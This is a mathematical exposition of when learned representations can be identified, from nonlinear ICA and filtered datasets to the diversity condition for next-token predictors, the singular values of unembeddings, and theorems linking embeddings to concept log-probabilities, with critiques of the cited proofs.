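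The learner gets one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. Each filter is more likely to keep documents in which certain concepts are close to target values, with a Gaussian tolerance around each target. The filter may depend only on the values of those concepts in a document.

One concept shows how this works. Let s be sentiment, and let two filters with tolerance 1 favor values near 1 and near −1. The log ratios of the filtered densities to the unfiltered density are

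−s²/2 + s + constant

−s²/2 − s + constant

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2s plus a constant. As in nonlinear ICA, the mixing function does not affect these ratios, so they determine sentiment up to shift and scale. Identifying one concept therefore requires three datasets, including the unfiltered one.

Rajendran and colleagues prove that n + 2 datasets can be enough for n elementary concepts, so seven can be enough for five concepts, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. This figure depends on filters that combine concepts. For two concepts, one filter could select on sentiment, another on formality, and a third on both with new target values. If every filter involved only one concept, their condition would require two target values for each concept, as in the example, for a total of 2n + 1 datasets, or 11 for five concepts. For every pair of concepts, there must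 also be a filter that involves the first but not the second, and another that involves the second but not the first.

In exchange for this saving, the method leaves everything outside the chosen concepts undetermined and does not recover a causal graph. Filtering for formal documents also selects more technical ones, so the filtered data do not show the effect of changing formality alone. The theorem also does not specify where suitably filtered datasets would come from.

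In simulations with two to four concepts and three to eight latent dimensions, the recovered concept values had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between 0.86 and 0.98. This score pairs each true variable with a learned one and averages the strength of the correlations, so 1 is perfect. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that the training data are diverse enough. They steered LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by adding vectors to its activations, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 25.7 to 29.5 percent. This result is evidence about steering, but they did not test whether the training data met the diversity condition.

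### Too few environments, or environments that shift together

When the changes are insufficient, the data may still determine some variables. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a camera filming a tree, a robot and a ball. The only action drives the robot's wheels and affects nothing else, so the learner can isolate the robot's position. The variables learned for the tree and the ball may still mix all three positions.

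Dependence over time can also help. If each object's position depends on its own past, the robot can push the ball, and both can bump into the tree, then the pattern of influences is sparse enough to separate all three. But if the robot also follows the ball, each influences the other, and the pattern no longer distinguishes the robot from the ball. The learner then recovers the tree separately and the robot and ball as a block, meaning that two learned variables together contain both positions, but each may mix the two.

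If z₁ and z₃ both cause z₂, all three are linked in the undirected graph, and the result of Zhang and colleagues allows every learned variable to be a blend of all three. The third-derivative method of Ng and colleagues isolates both causes here, but it needs more environments.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze environments that shift together in a related problem, where a learner looks for features whose relation to a label is stable across environments. Their model is linear and Gaussian, and they do not try to recover individual latent variables. Each unstable feature equals the label times a coefficient, plus noise. If the coefficients are the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable features.

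If the coefficients do vary, the critical number of samples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of stable ones, E now the number of environments, and γ a measure of how far the environments differ. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves the samples needed from each, so the total stays the same.

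This formula assumes that the environments differ in every unstable direction. A large γ doesn't guarantee that, since the environments could differ greatly in one feature and hardly at all in another. Differences among E environments span at most E − 1 dimensions, so exposing all d − k unstable directions takes at least d − k + 1 environments.

When Zhou and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6 in simulations, the share of stable features correctly selected rose from 0.20 to 1.0. Their default setting had 20 features, four of them stable, and four environments, although the general condition would require 17. The task was easier than the general problem because the stable features were separate coordinates, so a method only had to choose which coordinates to keep.

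Diverse environments do not guarantee that a practical algorithm will succeed, either. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, under a hardness assumption. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. A failed experiment may therefore be due to the algorithm as much as the data.

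### Tests with known causes

Tests on real data are rare because the true latent variables are usually unknown. Gamella and colleagues built such a test using a light tunnel, a chamber with a colored light source at one end, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several light sensors. The five latent causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. Gamella and colleagues set all five, so they know the true values. They also trained a simulator to produce similar images without the real equipment's noise.

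None of the three methods tested recovered the causes consistently, even though the causes for each method were generated according to its own assumptions, including the interventions it requires. Since the causes varied as the theory requires, the failures probably have an explanation other than insufficient variation.

The clearest case is the method that needs one intervention on each variable. Gamella and colleagues gave it 10,000 images from each of six environments, one without interventions and five with. Its MCC was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. The causes had the same distributions in both tests, and the main difference was the noise in the real images, which the method's model of the mixing function leaves out.

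The second method compares several views of the same scene, such as the camera image and a sensor reading, and looks for the causes they share. It recovered the light colors but not the polarizer angles, even though a sensor measured each angle almost perfectly. A network of the same design could predict the angles from the images when trained with the correct answers, so the images contained the necessary information. The method performed about as well on simulated images, so noise probably doesn't explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles are hard to extract from images without training on the correct answers.

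CITRIS, the third method, uses sequences and requires knowing which cause each intervention targeted. Its learned variables explained on average only 9 percent of the variance of their matching causes on real data and 12 percent on simulated data. The reason for CITRIS's low scores is unknown. Gamella and colleagues did not use a model-selection step from the original CITRIS work because it requires access to the true causes, and they could not rule out problems with the network architecture or the amount of data for either CITRIS or the multiview method.

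The tunnel tests the mixing function rather than the supply of environments. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on the supply of environments in *CausalVerse*, using simulated images and videos whose causes are known. In one experiment, they deliberately ran methods on data that violated the methods' assumptions. The table gives averages over three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and the refraction of light. R² measures how well the learned variables jointly predict the true ones, so a method that recovers the variables only as a block can still score highly.

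| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, trained on the true values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview learning | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The low MCC scores have different causes. The contrastive and multiview methods are designed to recover only blocks of variables, and their high R² suggests that they largely did. Mechanism sparsity assumes a sparse causal graph, which nobody imposed on these scenes. Sufficient Change is designed to separate individual variables, but it needs 2n + 1 environments for n changing variables. The data had four environments, enough for only one changing variable.

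Five video methods did even worse, and none had an MCC above 0.26 on either of two scenes. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty in one scene to the objects' small size, a problem of perception rather than of variation.

Two further experiments tested the role of environments. In images of people in different rooms, giving Sufficient Change the wrong environment labels produced an R² of −6.8, far worse than guessing the average value every time. Using one room instead of four lowered its scores only slightly. For the cylinder scene, Chen and colleagues generated a new dataset with enough environments for Sufficient Change. It had 40,040 images, about as many as the old one, but the MCC clearly improved, so at least part of the method's earlier shortfall on that scene came from too little variation rather than too few images.

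## The diversity condition for next-token predictors

In their theorem about next-token predictors, Roeder and colleagues compare two models directly, and their diversity condition applies to the vectors inside those models. The theorem involves no environments, interventions or causal graph.

### The theorem and its proof

Take two models, (f, g) and (f̃, g̃), whose vectors all have d entries. Suppose they give every token the same probability in every context. For any two tokens a and b, the first model's probabilities have the ratio

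p(a | x) / p(b | x) = exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b))

The sum in the softmax formula is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. The second model's ratio has the same form, and the two ratios are equal because the probabilities are. Taking logarithms gives

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(a) − g̃(b))

This equation holds in every context and for every pair of tokens. Now choose d pairs whose unembedding differences are linearly independent in both models. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L̃ for the second. The d equations then become one:

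Lᵀ f(x) = L̃ᵀ f̃(x)

A square matrix with independent columns is invertible, so

f̃(x) = A f(x), where A = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ

The matrix A depends only on unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. A similar argument with d independent embeddings shows that the inverse transpose of A maps one model's unembedding differences to the other's. Only the differences are determined, because adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the probabilities unchanged.

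Marconato and colleagues show that only one of the two models needs to satisfy the condition. The log odds f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) form a table with a row for each context x and a column for each pair of tokens a and b. If the first model's embeddings and unembedding differences both span all d dimensions, the table has rank d. The second model produces the same table from d-dimensional vectors, so its embeddings and unembedding differences must also span all d dimensions.

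Subtracting the log-probabilities of two tokens removes the softmax sum, just as subtracting the log-densities under two settings removed the volume term in nonlinear ICA. The d differences can come from d + 1 tokens.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose three tokens have unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a context with embedding (f₁, f₂), their scores are 0, f₁ and f₂, so the log odds of the second and third tokens against the first are f₁ and f₂. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the embedding must be (log 1.5, log 2.5), or about (0.41, 0.92).

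A second model might use the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). To produce the same probabilities, its embedding must satisfy f̃₁ + f̃₂ = f₁ and 2f̃₂ = f₂ in every context. So f̃₁ = f₁ − f₂/2 and f̃₂ = f₂/2, which means f̃ is an invertible linear map of f.

If the first model's last unembedding is changed to (2, 0), the scores become 0, f₁ and 2f₁. f₂ no longer affects any probability, so replacing it with its cube or a random number would leave the model's predictions exactly the same. There are still three tokens in two dimensions, but both unembedding differences now lie along one axis.

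The change also limits what the model can predict. The third token's log odds against the first are now always twice the second's, so the square of the second token's probability must equal the product of the other two probabilities. The model therefore can't produce the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, because 0.3² is 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10. Dependent unembeddings thus rule out some distributions over tokens, in addition to leaving part of the embedding undetermined.

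### A condition on the model, not the corpus

The diversity condition applies to the model's functions f and g, whereas the variability condition applies to the process that generates the data. A network with random weights can therefore satisfy the diversity condition before any training. No corpus can guarantee it, because a model whose output layer is restricted to rank one would violate it whatever text it was trained on.

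Web text therefore neither meets nor fails this condition by itself. It can influence whether training produces vectors that span the space and whether separately trained models make the same predictions, which is the theorem's other premise.

### Why the condition seems mild

Roeder and colleagues call the condition a mild assumption for neural networks because training starts from random weights. Suppose d − 1 random difference vectors are already independent. They span a subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and the next random vector has zero probability of landing in it. Roeder and colleagues argue that the property survives the weight updates during training.

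GPT-2 also has plenty of tokens. Its vocabulary contains 50,257, and the embeddings of its smallest version have 768 entries, so 769 suitable tokens would be enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* concludes from such figures that GPT-2 easily satisfies the condition.

This is a good argument that the differences are not exactly dependent. A large number of tokens adds little support, since any number of unembeddings can lie on one line. The argument from random weights is stronger but has two weaknesses.

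First, as with nearly dependent settings in nonlinear ICA, exact rank does not distinguish a strong direction from a negligible one. If the third unembedding in the example is (2, 0.001), the differences have rank two and the theorem applies, but raising f₂ by 1 changes the third token's odds by only 0.1 percent. Two models with identical predictions must still agree on f₂ up to the linear map, while models whose predictions differ very slightly could disagree about it substantially. Singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, measure this difference in strength. For the matrix of unembedding differences in this example, they are about 2.24 and 0.0004.

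Second, the condition can hold because of random initial weights rather than the data. Suppose training sets the first coordinates of the three unembeddings to 0, 1 and 2 but leaves the second coordinates at their tiny random starting values. The rank is then two, but only because of those random values, which would be different in another training run.

### Singular values in trained models

Measurements of trained models are more informative than the token count. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tracked the output layers of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the singular values became more equal during training, until the largest one abruptly became very large. Performance dropped at about the same time. The singular values of the larger models were more stable.

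The output matrix can have one very large singular value even when diversity is not close to failing. If all unembeddings contain the same large vector, that vector produces a large singular value but cancels from every difference between unembeddings. Godey and colleagues analyzed the output matrix itself, so their spectra do not separate a harmless shared component from a real concentration of the differences.

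Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, summarize the spectrum with the effective rank. To compute it, they scale the singular values to sum to one and take the exponential of their entropy. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, while two in the ratio 99 to 1 give about 1.06.

They trained 108 small models on the Pile, the dataset also used for Pythia. Models with nearly the same loss had very different effective ranks. Effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 among models with 28 million parameters and from 10 to 80 among models with 4 million, apparently as percentages of the maximum. Larger training batches raised it, and weaker weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, lowered it. The last-layer embeddings varied much less. So even with the same dataset, training choices strongly affect how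 evenly the unembeddings fill the space. The largest of these models had only 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and much larger ones may behave differently.

Weak directions can still matter to predictions. Some of the smallest models performed well despite an extremely low effective rank, but did much worse after Kulkarni and colleagues rounded their weights to lower precision. The rounding errors may have swamped weak directions that the predictions depended on, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

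Token frequency may explain part of the unevenness. In text, the kth most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to a power of 1/k (Zipf's law). *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of token embeddings along their kth strongest direction falls at the same rate until it drops below the noise. If the power were 1.5, the hundredth direction would have a thousandth of the variance of the first. The derivation concerns input embeddings, which only some models reuse as unembeddings. For the output layer, *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) links several strong directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B to groups of tokens and suggests that these tokens were over-represented in the training text. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the small Pythia models had almost uniform spectra for part of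 their training.

### How many dimensions text calls for

A stronger argument for diversity is based on the text itself. A model whose vectors have d entries cannot produce a table of log odds with rank above d. Yang and colleagues called this limit the softmax bottleneck and conjectured that natural language requires a high rank. If that rank is above d, training should favor solutions that use all d dimensions.

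To test how high an output layer's rank must be to predict well, Godey and colleagues froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. This suggests that at least several hundred directions in the output layer improve prediction, which the argument from random weights could not show.

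They also estimated the rank of text without a neural network. From several datasets, they built tables in which each row gives the observed next-token frequencies for one four-token context. Approximating a table with 1,000 or 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions. That is more than the width of most models, but the figure is hard to interpret because the tables contain probabilities, while the theorem concerns their logarithms. Rare contexts also inflate the rank. A context that occurs once produces a row with a single 1, and the rank of a table of such rows equals the number of distinct next tokens, even if those tokens were chosen at random.

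A high rank also creates a difficulty for the theorem. Marconato and colleagues point out that two models would make identical predictions if both reproduced the distribution of text exactly. A model with too few dimensions cannot do that, and no softmax model can give a probability of exactly zero to strings that never occur. So the shortage of dimensions that makes a model more likely to use its whole space also removes the simplest reason to expect two training runs to produce identical predictions.

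*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the analysis beyond a single next token. It uses a table in which each row is the beginning of a text and each column combines a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is that token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes any component that all unembeddings share.

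In the open model OLMo-7b, the ith singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536), so the thousandth was about a fortieth of the first. In OLMo-1b before training, the exponent was about −0.374, which would make the thousandth about a thirteenth of the first. The untrained network had the more even spectrum and would pass a test for full rank at least as easily as a trained one, so we can infer little from a pass about what a model has learned.

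Golowich and colleagues call the trained tables approximately low-rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) formalizes the exact version of this property, in which every row is a linear combination of a fixed number of basis rows, however large the table grows. Under a power law with any exponent above 1/2, a fixed number of directions is enough for a given accuracy. But with an exponent of 0.536, keeping 90 percent of the squared size of an unlimited table would take about 4 × 10¹³ directions. A table can therefore be "low rank" in this sense even if the representation uses its whole space. The tables do not directly test the diversity condition, because their rank can exceed d when they include many continuations.

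### Tokens that training barely touched

The condition treats all tokens alike, although some hardly ever occur in the training data. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately, from a smaller sample of text, so it can contain tokens that rarely or never appear in training. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Ordinary gradient descent shows what happens to such a token. After each prediction, the unembedding of token y changes by

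η (1 − p(y | x)) f(x) if y was the correct token

−η p(y | x) f(x) if it was not

where η is the step size. A token that never occurs receives only the second kind of update, which pushes it away from the embeddings of the contexts in the data. All such tokens move in much the same way, so they end up pointing in a similar direction, and the differences between them stay close to their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them.

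Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this shared direction, or the size of the input embedding, as an indicator to find candidate tokens in many open models. They then prompted each model to repeat the candidates and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 percent. They confirmed 10 such tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. These counts are probably low, because the tests covered only about the top 2 percent of each vocabulary. In OLMo, whose training data are public, the indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred.

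Removing under-trained tokens would still leave a model with at least d + 1 tokens. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions and more than 128,000 tokens, of which only 556 are under-trained. But these tokens can make a model appear more diverse than its training justifies. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the leftover random differences among its 3,161 under-trained tokens could satisfy the unembedding half of the condition on their own. A more meaningful test would exclude these tokens, or weight each token by its frequency, before computing the singular values.

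### What remains when the condition fails

Marconato and colleagues prove a version of the theorem without assuming the diversity condition. Suppose a model has three dimensions. Its embeddings lie in the plane of the first and second axes, and its unembedding differences lie in the plane of the first and third. Log odds are dot products of embeddings and unembedding differences. The second entry of an embedding and the third entry of an unembedding difference are therefore always multiplied by zero, so only the first axis affects predictions.

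The spaces spanned by the embeddings and the unembedding differences can meet at an angle. Let P_F and P_G be the projection matrices onto these two spaces, and let M be the image of P_F P_G. The predictions depend only on the embeddings' projection onto M and the unembedding differences' projection onto a matching space N. M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. It equals the rank of the table of log odds, so in principle it can be calculated from the predictions alone.

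Two models make the same predictions exactly when they are extended-linearly equivalent. This means that their effective complexities are equal, one invertible linear map relates their embeddings after projection onto M, and a compatible map relates their unembedding differences after projection onto N. The models can have different dimensions, which Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not allow. If both have dimension d and one satisfies the diversity condition, M and N are each the whole space, and the result reduces to that theorem.

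Outside M, the embeddings can differ in any way. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because the first entry is always 1, the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every token's score and has no effect on the probabilities. They add a wave to this coordinate, which bends straight lines into curves without changing any prediction. A linear readout that used this coordinate in the original model might have no linear counterpart in the new one.

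Real models do not seem to contain large distortions of this kind. Researchers often plot embeddings along their directions of greatest variance and find regular patterns, such as parallel lines between related pairs of words. Marconato and colleagues reason that large arbitrary distortions outside M would dominate the variance and hide these patterns. Either the diversity condition holds in these models, or something in the architecture or training keeps the free part small. The plots show only the few directions with the most variance, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

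### Directions that predictions leave free

The kernel of the unembedding matrix is the set of directions perpendicular to every unembedding, so moving along them changes no score. There can be one more independent direction that changes the scores but not the probabilities. In the example with (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the kernel contains only the zero vector, but changing the first coordinate still leaves every probability the same.

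In an ordinary transformer, the final embedding feeds only the output layer, so its content in these directions has no further effect. Some newer designs feed the vector back into the network for several steps before producing a token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) shows that perfect next-token prediction would not make such steps reliable. In its construction, one part of the hidden state determines the next-token probabilities, and the unembedding ignores the other part, which takes a random step each time. Predictions from the true state are as good as possible, but if a learned rule runs the state forward on its own, the expected squared error in the state grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching 8 after eight steps if the average squared step is 1.

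Hong's proof shows that this can happen, but not whether it does in a trained model. If a model satisfies the diversity condition exactly, no such direction exists at its output. But a direction with a very small singular value comes close, because the hidden state could move far along it before any token's probability changed noticeably.

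## From agreement between models to recovery of concepts

Agreement between two models does not show that either one recovers the concepts behind the text. Liu and colleagues address recovery in a theorem that models how discrete concepts generate each context and its next token.

### Text generated from discrete concepts

Let a configuration c be a complete list of concept values, such as past tense, positive sentiment and sport as the topic. The model of text is

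p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), with the sum running over all configurations

The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Different configurations may also produce the same sentence, and a writer's intent may have no effect on its wording.

The formula makes one strong assumption, that the context provides no further information about the next token once the configuration is given. Familiar concepts such as tense, sentiment and topic do not satisfy this. If a story has introduced a Dr. Okonkwo, the token after a later "Dr." depends on that name, which those concepts do not determine. The configuration would therefore have to include names, open brackets and half-finished words, which makes the list of concepts very long.

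Bayes' rule turns the model into an identity for each token:

log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) − Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x, y) + b(y)

Here b(y) does not depend on the context. As in the proof of linear identifiability, subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ from the equations for d other tokens removes the softmax sum. The result involves two matrices:

- U has the unembedding differences g(yⱼ) − g(y₀) as its columns.
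- D has the posterior differences p(c | yⱼ) − p(c | y₀) as its rows, with one column for each configuration.

If the contribution of the middle sum, called the remainder below, is negligible, then

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b, where A = (Uᵀ)⁻¹ D

The square brackets denote a vector with one entry for each configuration.

### Where variation in the text enters

The theorem requires U to be invertible, which is the unembedding half of the diversity condition, but it doesn't restrict the rank of D, the matrix that depends on the text. U describes a trained output layer and may be invertible only because of its random starting weights. D records how the probabilities of the configurations change from one token to another. If each token were equally common under all configurations, D would be zero, and the formula would give the same embedding for every context.

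The effect on a single concept is easiest to see when the concepts are independent given the context. According to the formula, a binary concept cₖ then adds

[p(cₖ = 1 | yⱼ) − p(cₖ = 1 | y₀)] × log [p(cₖ = 1 | x) / p(cₖ = 0 | x)]

to the log odds of yⱼ against y₀. Suppose that 90 percent of the uses of "superb" and 10 percent of the uses of "dreadful" occur in positive texts. The difference is 0.8, so a context that raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 2 raises the log odds of "superb" against "dreadful" by 1.6. For "the" and "of", the shares might be 51 and 50 percent, and the same context would change their log odds by only 0.02. If a concept's probability changed this little across the whole vocabulary, it would leave little trace in the predictions. A readout would have to magnify that trace a hundredfold, along with any errors in the model's predictions.

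We cannot separate two concepts if their probabilities always change in the same ratio, however large the changes are. Suppose that, compared with the reference token, three tokens change the probability of formality by 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of technicality by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. If F and T are the log odds of the two concepts given the context, we can recover only 2F + T from these three tokens. A fourth token with changes of −0.1 and 0.3 would let us solve for F and T separately.

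A condition on the rank of D would rule out such cases. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, restates the theorem with such a condition, which the current version of the original paper lacks. For k configurations, it requires a k × k matrix of posterior differences to be invertible. This can never hold exactly, because both posteriors sum to one, so their differences sum to zero and the matrix has rank at most k − 1.

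### From joint configurations to one block per concept

The width of the embedding sets another limit. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, D has 4,096 rows, so the embedding gives at most 4,096 independent combinations of the log-probabilities. That is enough for twelve binary concepts, which have 4,096 configurations and therefore 4,095 independent differences between log-probabilities. Thirteen concepts have 8,191 such differences, and twenty have 1,048,575.

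Even a complete set of joint log-probabilities would not give a linear readout of sentiment. The probability of positive sentiment is a sum over all configurations that include it, so a readout would have to exponentiate their log-probabilities, add the results and take a logarithm.

The theorem in *Concept Component Analysis* replaces the joint configurations with one block per concept:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x); …; log p(cₙ | x)] + b

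Each block contains the log-probabilities of one concept's possible values. Twenty binary concepts now have 40 entries instead of 1,048,576, and only 20 directions matter, because each concept contributes one direction, its log odds.

This simplification assumes that the context nearly determines every concept. The joint distribution of the concepts is then close, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the product of their separate distributions. But the divergence gives little weight to improbable configurations, while the formula uses the log-probabilities of all of them. Suppose a context makes a text formal and technical with probability 0.98, and informal and nontechnical with probability 0.02. The product gives the second combination a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, which is 50 times too small. If 0.02 falls to 0.002, the two distributions become closer overall, but the product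 for that combination is now 500 times too small. The block form is safer if the concepts are independent given the context, which formality and technicality probably are not.

Separate blocks also miss effects that depend on a combination of concepts. Suppose reviewers use "good" equally often in praise without a negation and in criticism with one, as in "not good". The word then leaves the probabilities of praise and negation at 50 percent each. Compared with a neutral token, "good" has posterior differences of zero for both concepts, although the combination strongly affects whether "good" comes next.

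Even if the block formula holds, it does not determine which direction belongs to which concept. A change to A can cancel any invertible linear map of the concept log-probabilities, just as a change to the unembeddings can cancel a linear map of the embeddings. Blended concepts therefore fit the embeddings as well as unblended ones. Liu, Gao and colleagues call the task of unmixing the concepts "inherently ill-posed" because many solutions produce the same representation, and add that the problem is worse when there are more concepts than dimensions.

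Their method therefore prefers solutions in which only a few concepts have high probability in any one context. Results on sparse dictionary learning guarantee a unique solution for some mixing matrices, but the researchers concede it is unclear whether A is one of them.

Liu, Gao and colleagues also ran a simulation with five binary variables and a ten-dimensional representation. Linear classifiers trained on labeled data predicted the variables with 92.3 percent accuracy. They take this as evidence that 32 dimensions, one for each joint configuration, are unnecessary. The accuracy shows that ten dimensions can hold the information needed for classification, but not whether the embedding is linear in the separate log-probabilities. The unmixing method, which used no labels, found features whose average correlation with the classifiers' outputs was 0.813.

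### The next token as an auxiliary variable

In nonlinear ICA terms, the next token acts as the auxiliary variable. Each token marks a setting, p(c | y) is the distribution of the concepts in that setting, and D contains the differences between settings. The vocabulary size is therefore the number of available settings. The table gives the smallest number of tokens that could provide enough independent differences.

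| What the theorem has to separate | Tokens needed for n variables | Tokens for n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous latent variables, under the variability condition | 2n + 1 | 41 |
| Binary concepts with one block each | n + 1 | 21 |
| All joint configurations of binary concepts | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

The guarantees also differ. The variability condition gives component-wise identifiability, while the other two counts allow at most a linear readout of the concepts. Finding the directions for that readout requires labels.

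GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would be enough for 25,128 latent variables by the 2n + 1 count, and Llama 3's vocabulary of more than 128,000 would be enough for about 64,000. This is only an analogy, because the variability condition concerns the slopes and curvatures of continuous densities, which discrete concepts do not have. It also requires the latent variables to be independent in each setting, which fixing the next token does not ensure. If joint configurations are counted instead, GPT-2's vocabulary could cover at most 15 binary concepts and Llama 3's at most 16. The embedding width is a tighter limit in both cases.

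A large vocabulary does not guarantee a high rank, either. The tokens "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" probably change the probabilities of most topics in nearly the same way, and common function words may hardly change them. The vocabulary has enough tokens for a plausible list of separate concepts, but the number of independent changes those tokens provide depends on how people use them.

To check diversity, Liu, Gao and colleagues selected tokens from Pythia models so that the unembedding differences were as independent as possible. The singular values became very small only in the last few dimensions. This supports the assumption that U is invertible but does not measure D.

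### Does the context determine the concepts?

Liu and colleagues make the remainder vanish by assuming that the context and the next token together nearly determine the configuration. They write ε for the total probability of all other configurations, and their result applies as ε approaches zero. The block theorem requires the context alone to nearly determine the configuration.

This is plausible for some concepts and some contexts. A few pages of a novel usually reveal its language and tense. But the single word "The" at the start of a document reveals almost nothing about its topic, and the language model has to compute an embedding there too. The model of text also allows for intentions that never show in the words. A longer context would not determine these intentions, so there is no reason to expect the approximation to improve for them.

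Liu, Gao and colleagues tested the assumption by training linear classifiers to distinguish the two sides of each of 27 contrasts, such as "accept" and "accepted". They measured the entropy of the classifiers' predictions, which is 0 bits for complete certainty and 1 bit for an even guess. The entropy was usually between 0.1 and 0.3 bits for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, and mostly below 0.15 bits for models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

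These numbers are low, but the inputs were individual words, many of which show the concept in their spelling, so the test is weak evidence about whether a passage determines its writer's attitude. The theorem also requires the joint entropy of all the concepts to be low. Twenty independent concepts with 0.15 bits each would have a joint entropy of 3 bits, as much uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely configurations.

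Liu and colleagues estimated ε more directly. For each input, they scaled the probabilities from 27 such classifiers to sum to one, then subtracted the largest from one. The 5th percentile of this estimate was 0.7473, so for 95 percent of inputs the leading concept had a share of about a quarter or less. They describe this value as small, but the theorem concerns values near zero.

The calculation also treats the concepts as competing alternatives, although a word can be both plural and capitalized. If two concepts were certain and the rest absent, each would have a share of one half, and the estimate of ε would be 0.5 even though nothing was uncertain. The figure is therefore weak evidence for or against the assumption.

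### When tokens differ too little

The proof also assumes that posteriors differ little between tokens. Liu and colleagues require the total variation distance between p(c | yⱼ) and p(c | y₀) to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. They justify the assumption by arguing that each token reflects only a few concepts, while each concept can appear through many tokens. They concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

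But these posterior differences are the rows of D. If they shrink, so does the term through which the concepts affect the embedding:

Σ [p(c | yⱼ) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x)

*Concept Component Analysis* has this problem. One of its lemmas should show that the remainder goes to zero, but as stated, it shows that the expression above goes to zero, which would remove the concepts from the formula.

This example compares the concept term with the true change in the predictions. Suppose that half of all texts are positive, that the probability of positive sentiment is 0.6 given token y₁ and 0.5 given y₀, and that no other concept matters. The table shows how much the log odds of y₁ against y₀ rise when a more informative context replaces one with no information about sentiment.

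| Probability of positive sentiment given the context | Rise according to the log-probability formula | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The formula gives 0.1 times the log odds of positive sentiment, which grow without limit as the context becomes more decisive. The actual rise cannot exceed log 1.2, or about 0.18, because even a reader certain that a text is positive expects y₁ only slightly more than before. The remainder is the difference between the two, so it is not negligible here.

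Making the tokens more similar shrinks the formula's absolute error toward zero, but only because the whole effect shrinks too. If the posterior given y₁ is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the entries in both columns shrink to about a tenth of their size, and the formula is still wrong by about the same proportion.

The proof needs a further assumption, the coverage condition, which has the same drawback. For every configuration, log p(c | x, yⱼ) and log p(c | x, y₀) may differ by at most δ, and δ has to approach zero. By Bayes' rule, their difference equals

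log [p(yⱼ | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(yⱼ | x) / p(y₀ | x)]

The left term is the same in every context. If two contexts leave the same configuration possible, the token log odds in each are within δ of that term, so they are within 2δ of each other. As δ approaches zero, the predictions for these tokens stop depending on the context. Smaller unembedding differences could keep the embeddings from shrinking, but dividing by those differences would magnify the remainder as much as the concept term.

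Liu and colleagues also state that the formula is exact when ε is zero. Their proof evaluates the remainder only at the correct configuration, where the log probability is zero. But the remainder is an average over every configuration compatible with the token, and those the context rules out contribute the logarithm of zero.

The formula can be exact even when the assumption of similar posteriors fails. Suppose "actor" always refers to a man and "actress" always to a woman, and writers otherwise use the two words identically. The two posteriors are then as far apart as possible, but the log odds of "actress" against "actor" still equal a constant plus the log odds, given the context, that the person is a woman.

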